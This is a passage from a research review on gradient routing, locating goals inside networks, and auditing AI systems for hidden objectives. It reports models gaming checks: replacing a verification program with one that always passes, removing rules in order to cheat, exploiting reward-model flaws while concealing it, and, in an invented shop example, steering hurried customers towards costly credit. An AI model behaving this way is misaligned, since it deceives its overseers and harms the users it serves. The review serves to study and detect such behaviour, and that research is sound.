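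Cloud and colleagues used this to divide an autoencoder's 32-number code. Gradients from the digits 0 to 4 passed only through the first half of the code, and those from 5 to 9 only through the second. A penalty on large numbers in the code encouraged the halves to specialise. The researchers then kept the encoder fixed and trained a separate decoder on each half. The decoder for the second half rebuilt the digits 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is much stronger evidence of missing information than a failed clustering attack, because the decoder had been trained on the correct images.

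The same technique can confine unwanted knowledge to a part of a language model that developers later delete. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for 20 tokens related to virology to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so it damaged the model generally. They repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, then tried to restore the lost knowledge by training on two biology examples. Afterward, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above on ordinary text. Some of the knowledge was still missing, but most of the initial effect had disappeared, and training on only two examples is a weak test of whether the knowledge can be restored.

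Leaving the unwanted text out of training would be simpler, but developers can rarely find all of it. Routing can help with the text they miss, through an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once labelled examples have taught a removable part of the network about virology, that part also becomes active on unlabelled virology text. It reduces the errors on that text, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

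In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much part of a network still learns from data meant to be kept out of it. Their method, selective gradient masking, blocks updates to chosen weights rather than gradients passing through a layer. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, trying to keep the Spanish in a small removable part. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label and so could update the whole network. After they deleted the removable part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

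They also trained a model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Reaching the same performance on other subjects took 5–6% more computation than ordinary training. Restoring its biology knowledge to the level of an ordinary model took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for a model never trained on articles about biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. It took only 50 steps for a model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal vectors on unwanted topics.

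Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a model with a shared core and a removable module for each sensitive subject. After removing a module, they measured the model's remaining capability in that subject as the fraction of ordinary training needed to reach the same performance, so a lower score means less capability remained. When half the labels were missing, their method scored 0.60 and data filtering scored 0.85. The two methods performed about equally with complete labels, including after attempts to retrain the missing subject.

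Their core was not fully isolated, because about half of the batches on sensitive subjects also updated it in the main experiments. Filtering does not reduce the score to zero either. In a test on children's stories, a model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, because it had learned most of what it needed from other stories.

Fully blocking an objective's gradients from a module can substantially reduce a system's performance. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) describes an image-search system in which a removable branch trains on data that the developer may later have to delete. The paper reports that blocking that data's gradients from the core lowered mean average precision, a measure of how well the system ranks search results, by 10.7 points. Without the block, the core learned from the data it was supposed to do without.

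### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These methods shape a network as it learns, whereas *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from finished mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Its method, REX, copies the experts whose usage on hazardous text most exceeds their usage on general text. Hazardous text then updates only the copies, while general text updates only the original experts. REX then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

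The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The last stage is ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, with life-science material left out:

| Model | Original | REX, before fine-tuning | REX, after | RMU alone, before | RMU alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
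| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

REX kept out much more of the knowledge than RMU alone, though some of it returned in all three models. But REX also lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 82.4% to 77.2%, while the score stayed at 82.4% with RMU.

The comparison favours REX because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned its models with the removable experts attached and deleted them afterwards, so the experts could absorb relevant updates. Someone who fine-tunes the public version would not have those experts, and the knowledge might return faster. Moving knowledge into new experts is also only part of the method. In Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the score to 64.3%, and the round of RMU produced the rest of the drop.

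### Routing rewards

Cloud and colleagues also tried gradient routing on a small agent that could walk to either of two squares, a diamond or a ghost. They wanted it to choose diamonds, but the training program could identify only some of the squares. When it could identify a square, it sent the update to either a diamond module or a ghost module. After training, they switched the ghost module off. With 5% of squares identifiable, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many identifiable squares.

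Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply the idea to reward hacking in language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game in which it returns both a solution and the program that checks it. A monitor could detect only one cheat, replacing the check with one that always passes. When they penalised that cheat, the model stopped using it and in about 26% of its attempts removed the rule against reusing numbers instead.

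Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model and leaves the rewards unchanged. Attempts that the monitor flags update only one of the adapters, which the developers delete after training. All other attempts update both. With both adapters in place, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, it almost never cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original model in a version of the game that doesn't allow cheating. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

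Even when the flagged attempts' gradients are blocked, their rewards can still influence the remaining adapter. Ward and colleagues train with GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the group average, so high rewards for cheating would raise that average and make honest attempts look worse. To prevent this, they leave flagged attempts out of the average. The standard deviation that scales the result still includes those attempts, so they can slightly affect the size of the remaining adapter's updates.

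Undetected cheats are a bigger concern, because they earn full reward and update both adapters. Hardly any appeared in the arithmetic game, because the model was already earning its reward from the cheat the monitor could detect. Six simpler tasks used a much smaller model. In some of them, undetected cheating continued throughout training, but deleting the adapter still reduced it more than any other method did.

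GRAFT often does worse than a penalty on the intended task. If the model comes to cheat on every attempt, no honest attempts are left to reinforce. Some of what the model learns from honest attempts may also end up in the adapter that the developers delete. In the simpler tasks, Ward and colleagues had to train the adapter they kept on its own from time to time. Without that, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six. Deleting the other adapter can also leave some cheating behind if what that adapter learns from detected cheats does not carry over to undetected ones.

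## Locating a system's goal in its parts

Gradient routing works because developers decide before training which part of a network will absorb an unwanted behaviour. Nobody makes that decision for an ordinary network, so locating its goal requires a search after training. The claim that "the goal is in this part" can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

A decoding test shows whether a probe can read the objective from the part's output. A training test shows whether training on the objective put that information there, and an intervention test shows whether changing the information inside the part changes what the whole system pursues.

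A part can easily pass one test and fail another. Raw viewing records pass a decoding test if a probe can predict purchases from them, even though no training has shaped them. The platform's encoder passes a training test if it does better than suitable controls, but researchers cannot run an intervention test on it until it is connected to a system that makes choices. A part passes an intervention test only if changing it makes the agent competently pursue something else. If researchers delete a part and the agent stops reaching anything, they have learned only that the agent needed that part.

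*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares decoding with intervention in three language models. Pushing the models' internal vectors along the directions that best separated true from false (AUC about 0.96) had little effect. In Gemma, the direction between the two classes' averages was a poor probe (AUC 0.596), but pushing along it changed the model's behaviour. This is likely because a good probe needs a direction with little noise, whether or not later layers use it.

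Researchers can apply the training test by comparing a model before and after training. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, ran both versions on the same text, and copied the outputs of selected components from the fine-tuned version into the original. Copying the outputs of five of the 408 components recovered over 90% of the improvement on general-knowledge and biomedical questions, but 34% on maths problems.

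The improvement was in the probability of the reference answer, including the marker that ends it. That marker accounted for 89% of the gain on general knowledge and at least 60% on biomedicine, but only 6% on maths. Neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one did better than chance on the general-knowledge questions. On the first two tasks, then, the five components probably carried mostly a habit of stopping after a short answer. A simple change like this may be easy to locate even if more complex ones are not.

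### One system, many divisions

Watching what a system does cannot show how the work divides between its encoder f and its head h. Let A be any invertible map, one whose input can always be worked out from its output. Then

h(f(x)) = (h ∘ A⁻¹)((A ∘ f)(x))

where ∘ means applying one function after another. The right-hand side describes a system with encoder A ∘ f and head h ∘ A⁻¹. Its output is the same for every input.

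In the earlier example, users buy only if they have visited exactly one of two pages. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, a and b, which record the visits, and the head works out whether exactly one of them is 1. Let A replace a with the head's answer and leave b unchanged. A is invertible because the answer and b together determine a. The new encoder outputs the answer directly, so the new head only has to copy it. Both systems make the same predictions, but a linear probe on the encoder's output finds nothing about the label in the first system and predicts it perfectly in the second.

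Training may narrow the possibilities. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that, for a large family of models that predict labels, training with unlimited data and computation determines the learned representation up to a linear transformation. That would exclude the nonlinear change in the example, but A could still reverse the sign of every number, so that high numbers mean "non-buyer" instead of "buyer", and the head could reverse them back.

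A system's behaviour also leaves its goal ambiguous. A planner that perfectly maximises a reward chooses the same actions as one that perfectly minimises the reward's negative. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the same behaviour can be split into a planning method and a reward in more than one way, and that preferring simpler splits does not identify the right one. An observer has to add assumptions about which rewards are likely or how well the agent plans.

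Someone with access to the weights can see which encoder and head a system has, but more than one explanation of how it works may still fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a search through every candidate explanation of some very small networks that had learned logical functions. Several circuits reproduced each network's behaviour, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

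### A swap experiment

A more direct approach is to swap parts between systems with different goals. Suppose an agent earns reward for walking to a red square. Researchers copy it and continue training the copy with the reward moved to a blue square. They then pair each agent's encoder with each agent's head and test all four combinations in levels that contain both squares.

The numbers below are invented. Each entry gives the percentage of episodes that end at the blue square, then the percentage that end at the red one:

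| Encoder | Head | Head decides | Encoder decides | Either is enough | Both are needed | Parts do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 4 / 94 | 4 / 94 | 4 / 94 | 4 / 94 | 4 / 94 |
| new | old | 6 / 91 | 92 / 5 | 89 / 8 | 9 / 88 | 5 / 6 |
| old | new | 93 / 4 | 7 / 90 | 91 / 6 | 11 / 85 | 4 / 7 |
| new | new | 95 / 3 | 95 / 3 | 95 / 3 | 95 / 3 | 95 / 3 |

If the head determines the system's goal, the old encoder's output already contained the information needed to find blue squares. The new encoder may still differ from the old one, but pairing it with the old head does not change the goal.

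If the encoder determines where the agent goes, the old head may just steer towards whatever the encoder marks as the target. It is then unclear whether the new encoder contains a new goal or represents colours incorrectly. Researchers could test this by attaching the new encoder to another head, trained to name colours from the old encoder's output. If that head labelled the blue square red, the new encoder would be misrepresenting colours in general.

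When either new part is enough to send the agent to the blue square, the change is redundant, and putting back one old part would not restore the old goal. When both new parts are needed, each has shifted towards blue, but not far enough to change the goal alone. In the last column, the mixed agents reach neither square, which isn't evidence about their goals because the old and new parts may just use different internal codes. A useful control is a copy of the original agent that keeps training on the red square for the same length of time. If its parts also fail when combined with the old ones, the problem is ordinary drift.

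Starting both agents from the same weights makes such failures less likely. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) swapped parts between driving agents that had trained separately. Even when both agents had learned the same task against the same green background, the combinations scored only 175 on average. The average rose to 822 after the researchers used matching pairs of images to fit an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) from one encoder's outputs to the other's.

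After translation, controllers trained for slow driving also worked with encoders from other agents, scoring 746 to 824. This fits the view that the encoder supplies features and the controller uses them to select actions. But the other task variations only reordered the car's controls or removed one, which hardly changes the goal.

Translation can also hide the effect that a swap should reveal. Suppose the blue-seeking agent's encoder has exchanged its numbers for red and blue. A map fitted to reproduce the old encoder's outputs will exchange them back, and the old head will steer the agent to the red square. The experiment would then wrongly suggest that the head determines the goal. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same team, introduced a method with the same weakness. It describes each vector by its cosine similarity to a set of reference examples,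 and exchanging the same two numbers in every vector leaves those similarities unchanged.

Training a small connecting layer, as in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), carries a different risk in a goal swap, because a layer trained on either reward could itself supply the goal. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that such layers could connect parts from very different depths and still give high accuracy. They suspect that the connecting layer finds some other representation that happens to work.

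### Interventions in game-playing agents

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

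"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" studies an agent trained to reach cheese that was always near the top-right corner of the maze during training. About halfway through the network, the researchers identified 11 of 128 channels whose activity tracked the cheese's location. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps onto the maze. The researchers replaced these channels' values with values from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 values often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze.

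Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable".

But most of these edits change where the network registers cheese. An agent with a fixed goal of reaching cheese would respond the same way to false information about where the cheese is. The team also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. Subtracting it often made the agent act as if there were no cheese, but adding it did not make the agent seek cheese more. These results are easier to explain if the vector represents the presence of cheese than if it represents a desire for cheese. A clearer test of the goal would change how the agent chooses between the cheese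 and the corner without changing where it registers either.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes were far more accurate when trained on the agent's internal activity than on the raw board, and they worked about equally well at all three of the network's main layers.

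The team then added the probes' vectors to the agent's activity to make it take a longer route than usual. Edits concerning the agent's own path worked in 90–99% of attempts, compared with 28–34% for random vectors. Edits concerning the path of a box worked in 56% of attempts at the first layer and 81% at the third, compared with 32% and 4% for random vectors at those layers. The agent's internal plan therefore influences its moves.

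An attempt counted as a success only if the agent still solved the puzzle, so the edits changed its plan but not its goal. There is also some evidence linking the plan to training, since the probes improved over the first 50 million steps as the agent became better at using extra thinking time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces how a similar agent stores and extends its plan, so it also concerns the plan more than the goal.

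### Goals and values in language models

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a list of small programming tasks and looked for the point where it selected the next one. They found 122 attention heads, the units that make up attention layers, whose combined output identified the upcoming task several tokens before the model began it. Copying that output into the model as it processed a program in another language made it carry out the same task there up to 96% of the time, counting partial versions.

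The model still mostly did the right task when the task description was hidden from nearly all the upper-layer heads other than the 122. It also did well when the description was hidden from only those 122, and its performance fell sharply only when the description was hidden from 250 heads. The 122 heads are therefore enough to carry the sub-goal but not necessary.

The model appears to keep re-reading its instructions. In another experiment, the 250 heads received another prompt's task description while the rest of the model received the original, and the model switched to the other prompt's next task about 94% of the time. Training gave the model the ability to find the next unfinished task, but the particular task came from the prompt, so the weights are the wrong place to look for a goal such as "check for palindromes". Sen Sharma and colleagues also point out that a repeatedly reconstructed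 sub-goal does not qualify as a goal on some philosophical accounts, which require an agent to hold a goal continuously.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), two models chose between pairs of tasks, and the researchers converted the choices into a score for each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the models' internal vectors. The probe predicted preferences between new tasks, and its score for a task changed when the model's evaluation of the task changed. Steering the models along the probe's direction changed their choices, which is closer to changing a goal than rerouting a Sokoban agent is. The study does not show when the direction arose, because that would require comparing the models with earlier versions.

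The evidence for a "reward subsystem" is weaker. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and found that the probes needed under 1% of the numbers in a layer's output. Setting those numbers to zero in one layer lowered the model's accuracy on a maths test from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. In one of those layers, the same procedure had little effect on the model's recall of facts. Setting randomly chosen numbers to zero had almost no effect on maths accuracy.

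This shows that the model relies on those numbers to reason, but a model that fails at maths has not acquired a different goal. Predicting success is also more like confidence than desire. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the selected numbers may overlap with unusually large ones that the network relies on for other reasons. They found similar sets of numbers in several models, including general-purpose ones, so training on maths rewards may not have created these sets.

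*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to recover the goal's approximate location on a grid. The probes recovered less of this information after the model had reasoned. The paper leaves effective interventions to future work, so it tests only whether the location can be decoded.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

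*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used facts to test the natural assumption that a system should be changed where the relevant information is. Causal tracing, the paper's main method for locating a fact, starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring the original internal vectors at a few layers brings back some of that probability. The layers that bring back the most appear to carry the fact.

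Hase and colleagues used tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and then edited the weights of different layers to make the model give false answers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised that to only 94.8%.

Tracing had little variation to explain in those figures, because edits at every tested layer except the last succeeded more than 96% of the time on average. But the conclusion does not depend on these high success rates. Across several other editing methods and aims, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They still think tracing helps show where the model carries a fact, but they consider that a different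 question from where to edit it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, challenged the inference that a behavior is located wherever an edit successfully changes it. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and made its answers more truthful by editing them. With the original kind of edit, these heads worked much better than random ones. When Wang and Veitch instead searched for the best possible edit at each location, 16 random heads often did as well as the 16 chosen with probes. They then tried editing single heads, choosing 24 at random. For five of these, editing that head alone worked as well as fine-tuning the model.

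Later results are mixed. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), tracing matched the best layers for editing very closely in one model (a correlation of 0.98) but much less closely in another (0.33). *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that limiting an edit to the layers that tracing identified helped in one model and hurt in another. Neither of two rules predicted which would happen. Asiaee found that adapters on the blocks with the highest-ranked attention heads did slightly worse on maths than adapters on random blocks.

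The strongest evidence for localisation comes from *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a paper on removing hazardous knowledge from language models. Changing a few modules picked out by localisation generally removed much more of this knowledge than changing the same number of random modules in the same way. The advantage shrank as more modules were changed. This shows that location matters when a given kind of edit is applied to a few modules, which is compatible with Wang and Veitch's finding that a better edit can succeed elsewhere.

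Trying a weak version of an intervention may be more useful than mapping the system in more detail. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that the response to a weak intervention predicted the results of stronger ones well, while locating the fact added little to those predictions.

### Spread through the system or concentrated downstream

One view is that a goal belongs to the whole system. The maze agent tracks cheese in many parts of its network, Sen Sharma and colleagues had to blind 250 heads before their model failed at its task, and Bush and colleagues could redirect their agent at every layer. But Wang and Veitch's argument that a successful edit in one place is weak evidence that the goal is there also applies to edits in many places, because researchers can often redirect a system anywhere along the path between its input and its actions.

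The other view is that encoders hold features and a smaller downstream part holds the goal. This part could be very small, because if an encoder already represents 1,000 kinds of object, about ten bits are enough to specify which kind to seek. When developers freeze an encoder and train only a new head, the new objective must be in the head. The assembly-line example also fits this view, because the inspector's encoder separates good parts from defective ones regardless of which kind is rewarded.

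Where a training objective has its effect depends on which parts of the system can change and on their starting weights. Developers can freeze the later layers and train an encoder in front of them, so the goal is not always in the later layers. Even when both parts train together, the conservation law allows the encoder to learn nearly the whole prediction rule.

Split-learning results count against the strongest form of the downstream view, in which encoders contain only general features. Trained encoders helped an attacker predict labels far better than random encoders did, and fine-tuning made the opinions expressed in film reviews dominate the encoder's output. The head may still hold more usable label information than the encoder.

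These results are much weaker evidence about goals. They do not show that the encoder contains a goal, because in model completion the new head learns which group contains the buyers from the attacker's labelled examples, and the encoder only has to keep the groups apart. They also do not show that a goal is spread across the parts, because finding the labelling rule on both sides of the cut does not show that both sides steer the system. To test either view, researchers would have to connect such an encoder to a system that makes choices, reverse its reward, and swap the parts.

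## Auditing a system built from several models

Few auditors can retrain a commercial system with its reward reversed, but they can use the system's history to narrow down what each part could have learned. They may also be able to compare the system with older versions.

Suppose an online bicycle shop builds an assistant that recommends bicycles and payment plans. An encoder turns a customer's viewing record into a vector. A retriever uses the vector and the customer's question to choose and rank five pages from the shop's files. A language model reads the vector, the question and the pages, and writes a reply. To work out a monthly payment, it sends the figures to a calculator.

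The shop bought the encoder from the media platform, which had trained it on an advertiser's purchase labels. The shop froze the encoder and trained an adapter on top of it to help the language model predict replies written by sales staff. It then trained the retriever on the language model's loss, as in REPLUG, using old chats that ended in a sale. Finally, it trained the language model by policy gradient, with a reward of 1 whenever a customer bought something. An engineer forgot to freeze the adapter during this run, so gradients from the reward reached it too.

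### Tracing each part

The auditor starts by listing which gradients reached each part and finding its last independent version, meaning the latest one from before the shop's training:

| Part | Gradients that reached it | Last independent version | What the shop changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Purchase labels, at the platform | The encoder as delivered | Nothing |
| Adapter | Staff replies, then the sales reward | The encoder with no adapter | All the adapter's weights |
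| Retriever | The language model's loss on successful chats | The public retriever it started from | Its weights |
| Language model | The sales reward | The model before reward training | Its weights |
| Calculator | None | The same program | Nothing |

The auditor can check the "nothing" entries by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any stored number changes. If the encoder's hash matches that of the delivered copy, the shop's training did not change the encoder. The encoder may still contain a great deal about purchases from the platform's training, and the auditor would need the platform's earlier weights to measure that.

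The adapter learned from staff replies first and then from the reward, so the auditor also needs a copy of the adapter saved between the two runs to separate their effects. If one of the adapter's weights rose by 0.3 overall, training on the staff replies might have caused the whole increase, or it might have raised the weight by 1.0 before training on the reward lowered it by 0.7.

Next the auditor trains linear probes to predict which customers will accept a payment plan without comparing prices. Suppose a probe is right 71% of the time from the raw viewing records, 74% from the delivered encoder, 75% after the adapter's first run and 88% after its second. The reward run then made this trait much easier to read, although nobody had asked the adapter to represent it. (Checking for memorised labels of individual customers would take a different baseline, such as the reconstruction advantage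 or random labels added before training.)

For the retriever and the language model, the auditor can give the old and new versions the same inputs and compare their rankings and replies. The calculator has learned nothing, but its log is still useful because it records the language model's queries, which the sales objective can influence. Suppose the language model always requests the monthly payment over 60 months and never the total cost. For a €1,200 bicycle at 20% annual interest, the calculator correctly returns about €32 a month, and the customer is never told that the total is about €1,908.

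### Replacing parts

The auditor now puts old versions back and counts how often the assistant recommends the costliest plan to customers in a hurry. These figures are also invented:

| Retriever | Language model | Costliest plan recommended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| old | old | 4 |
| new | old | 6 |
| old | new | 5 |
| new | new | 61 |

In the old chats, hurried customers often signed up for the most expensive plan, so the new retriever puts that plan's page first for them. The old language model reads all five pages and recommends the cheapest plan, whatever order the pages are in. Reward training has taught the new language model to recommend the plan on the first page, because quick answers sell more bicycles. This does no harm with the old retriever, which puts the cheapest plan first.

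If each new part had acted independently, the two together would have given about 4 + 2 + 1 = 7%. The other 54 percentage points come from combining them. An auditor who examined the retriever alone might notice the new ranking but would have little reason to worry, and the language model would pass any test that listed the cheapest plan first. The assistant behaves as if it had a goal of selling expensive credit to hurried people, although neither part has that goal.

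An auditor who adds new parts to the old system one at a time would miss this, because the rate never rises above 6%. Restoring old parts to the finished system one at a time would reveal it, because either restoration lowers the rate from 61% to 5% or 6%. When either new part is enough on its own to raise the rate, only adding parts would reveal the problem, so an auditor should do both. For ten parts, that means testing 22 systems, including the fully old and fully new ones, instead of all 1,024 combinations. Even together, the two tests could miss more complicated dependencies, and as in any swap test, old and new parts may be incompatible.

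Testing only the finished assistant has the opposite weakness, because it can miss what a component has learned. Suppose the shop fixes the problem by making the language model list the cheapest plan first, and the assistant passes every test. The adapted encoder still makes it easy to tell which customers don't compare prices. If the shop sells that encoder to a lender, the lender can add a new head, as in model completion, and train it on a few labelled examples to set interest rates. The lender's product would then benefit from a sales reward that the lender never used. Tests of the bicycle assistant's replies would not have shown this, but the probe results would if the shop passed them on with the encoder.

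### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The shop's auditor knew which customer trait to probe for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an auditor can discover what a model learned without knowing what to look for. The study used 33 language models with narrow extra training. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning.

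Their method runs the earlier and later versions on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and computes

δⱼ = average of (h_after,ⱼ − h_before,ⱼ)

where h is the internal vector at the middle layer and j is one of the first five tokens. They translated δ into words and also added it to the later model's vectors while the model answered ordinary requests. For the cat-loving model, the words included "tiger" and "kitty", and a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced one about "cozy cat coffee".

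They then gave these results to an AI agent, which had to work out the purpose of the training without seeing the training data. Each question it asked went to both versions of the model:

| What the agent had | Found the broad purpose (%) | Found most details (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal differences and 5 questions | 91 | 30 |
| Internal differences only | 82 | 24 |
| 50 questions, no internal differences | 39 | 1 |

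The "broad purpose" standard is easy to meet. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the agent only had to identify the topic. But the agent that wasn't given the internal differences could also compare the two versions' answers, so the internal differences clearly helped. The method worked about as well when the earlier version predated the model's chat training, so an auditor without the immediately preceding version may be able to use an older one.

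Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. The training texts all share a theme, so the model does better by representing that theme all the time, even on unrelated text. When the researchers replaced the part of the later model's vectors along δ with the earlier model's values, predictions of the training texts got worse, but predictions of ordinary text improved in two of the three models tested.

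The traces weakened sharply when the training data included even one ordinary text for every ten on the theme. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded the lowest passing grade. The kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. In the bicycle assistant, the method would therefore be most likely to work on parts trained only on sales chats. It would be much harder to use on a language model whose developer mixed many tasks and rewards.

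Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined whether such test models are unrealistically easy to audit. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted their seven training methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Whether auditing tools could find the quirk still depended heavily on the method. One of the most realistic methods, which built the quirk into the model's original post-training data, usually produced some of the hardest models to audit.

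Distillation also made quirks harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained student models on the written answers of quirky teacher models, using a different base model from the teachers' to avoid subliminal learning. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for directly trained models and 16.3% of the time for the students. A quirk that passes through another model's outputs may leave a weaker trace than one trained directly into the model.

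Mixing in ordinary data did not reliably hide a quirk from the oracle. In eight comparisons with equal amounts of quirk and ordinary data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The tools and models differed from those of Minder and colleagues, so both results can be right, but an auditor should not rely on either pattern.

Poorly made test models can also be too hard to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined released models that follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The original training had taught them to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and some gave no reasons even when asked. After Wang and colleagues retrained them with DPO, the models regained much of their general ability. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate vectors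 into words, tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models that recovered most. This is a correlation, but it means damage to a test model can make an auditing tool look worse than it is.

An auditor may not always need a model's internal vectors. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding unexpected differences in behaviour between models. A language model that described the differences in words did about as well as a method based on a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal vectors down into features people can interpret. Being able to run an old version of a model may therefore be useful even to an auditor who cannot inspect its internal vectors.

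### Finding a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), tested a complete audit. They taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

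Four teams provide only suggestive evidence about access, but later work supports part of it. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an AI agent that repeated the same audit. It succeeded in 13% of attempts on its own and in 42% when a supervising program pooled the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to its success. The developers had also used this audit while building the agent, so its success rates on other models may be lower.

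Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then used DPO to reward answers that exploited all but five of these flaws. The model also began exploiting the remaining five. It had apparently learned to do whatever the documents described as favoured by reward models, not just the habits that DPO had reinforced.

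The replica was harder to expose by prompting. When Marks and colleagues asked their model to continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the continuations revealed information about the flaws. The same method almost never worked on the replica after it was trained in concealment. A sparse autoencoder made for the original Llama did find a feature that became active when the replica exploited a flaw. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and nobody tested whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

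Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour at the end of every attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was correct, which is a generous standard.

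The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered internal vectors helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training in concealment, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with stronger training in concealment. In some cases a tool produced good evidence, but the agent misread it or never followed it up.

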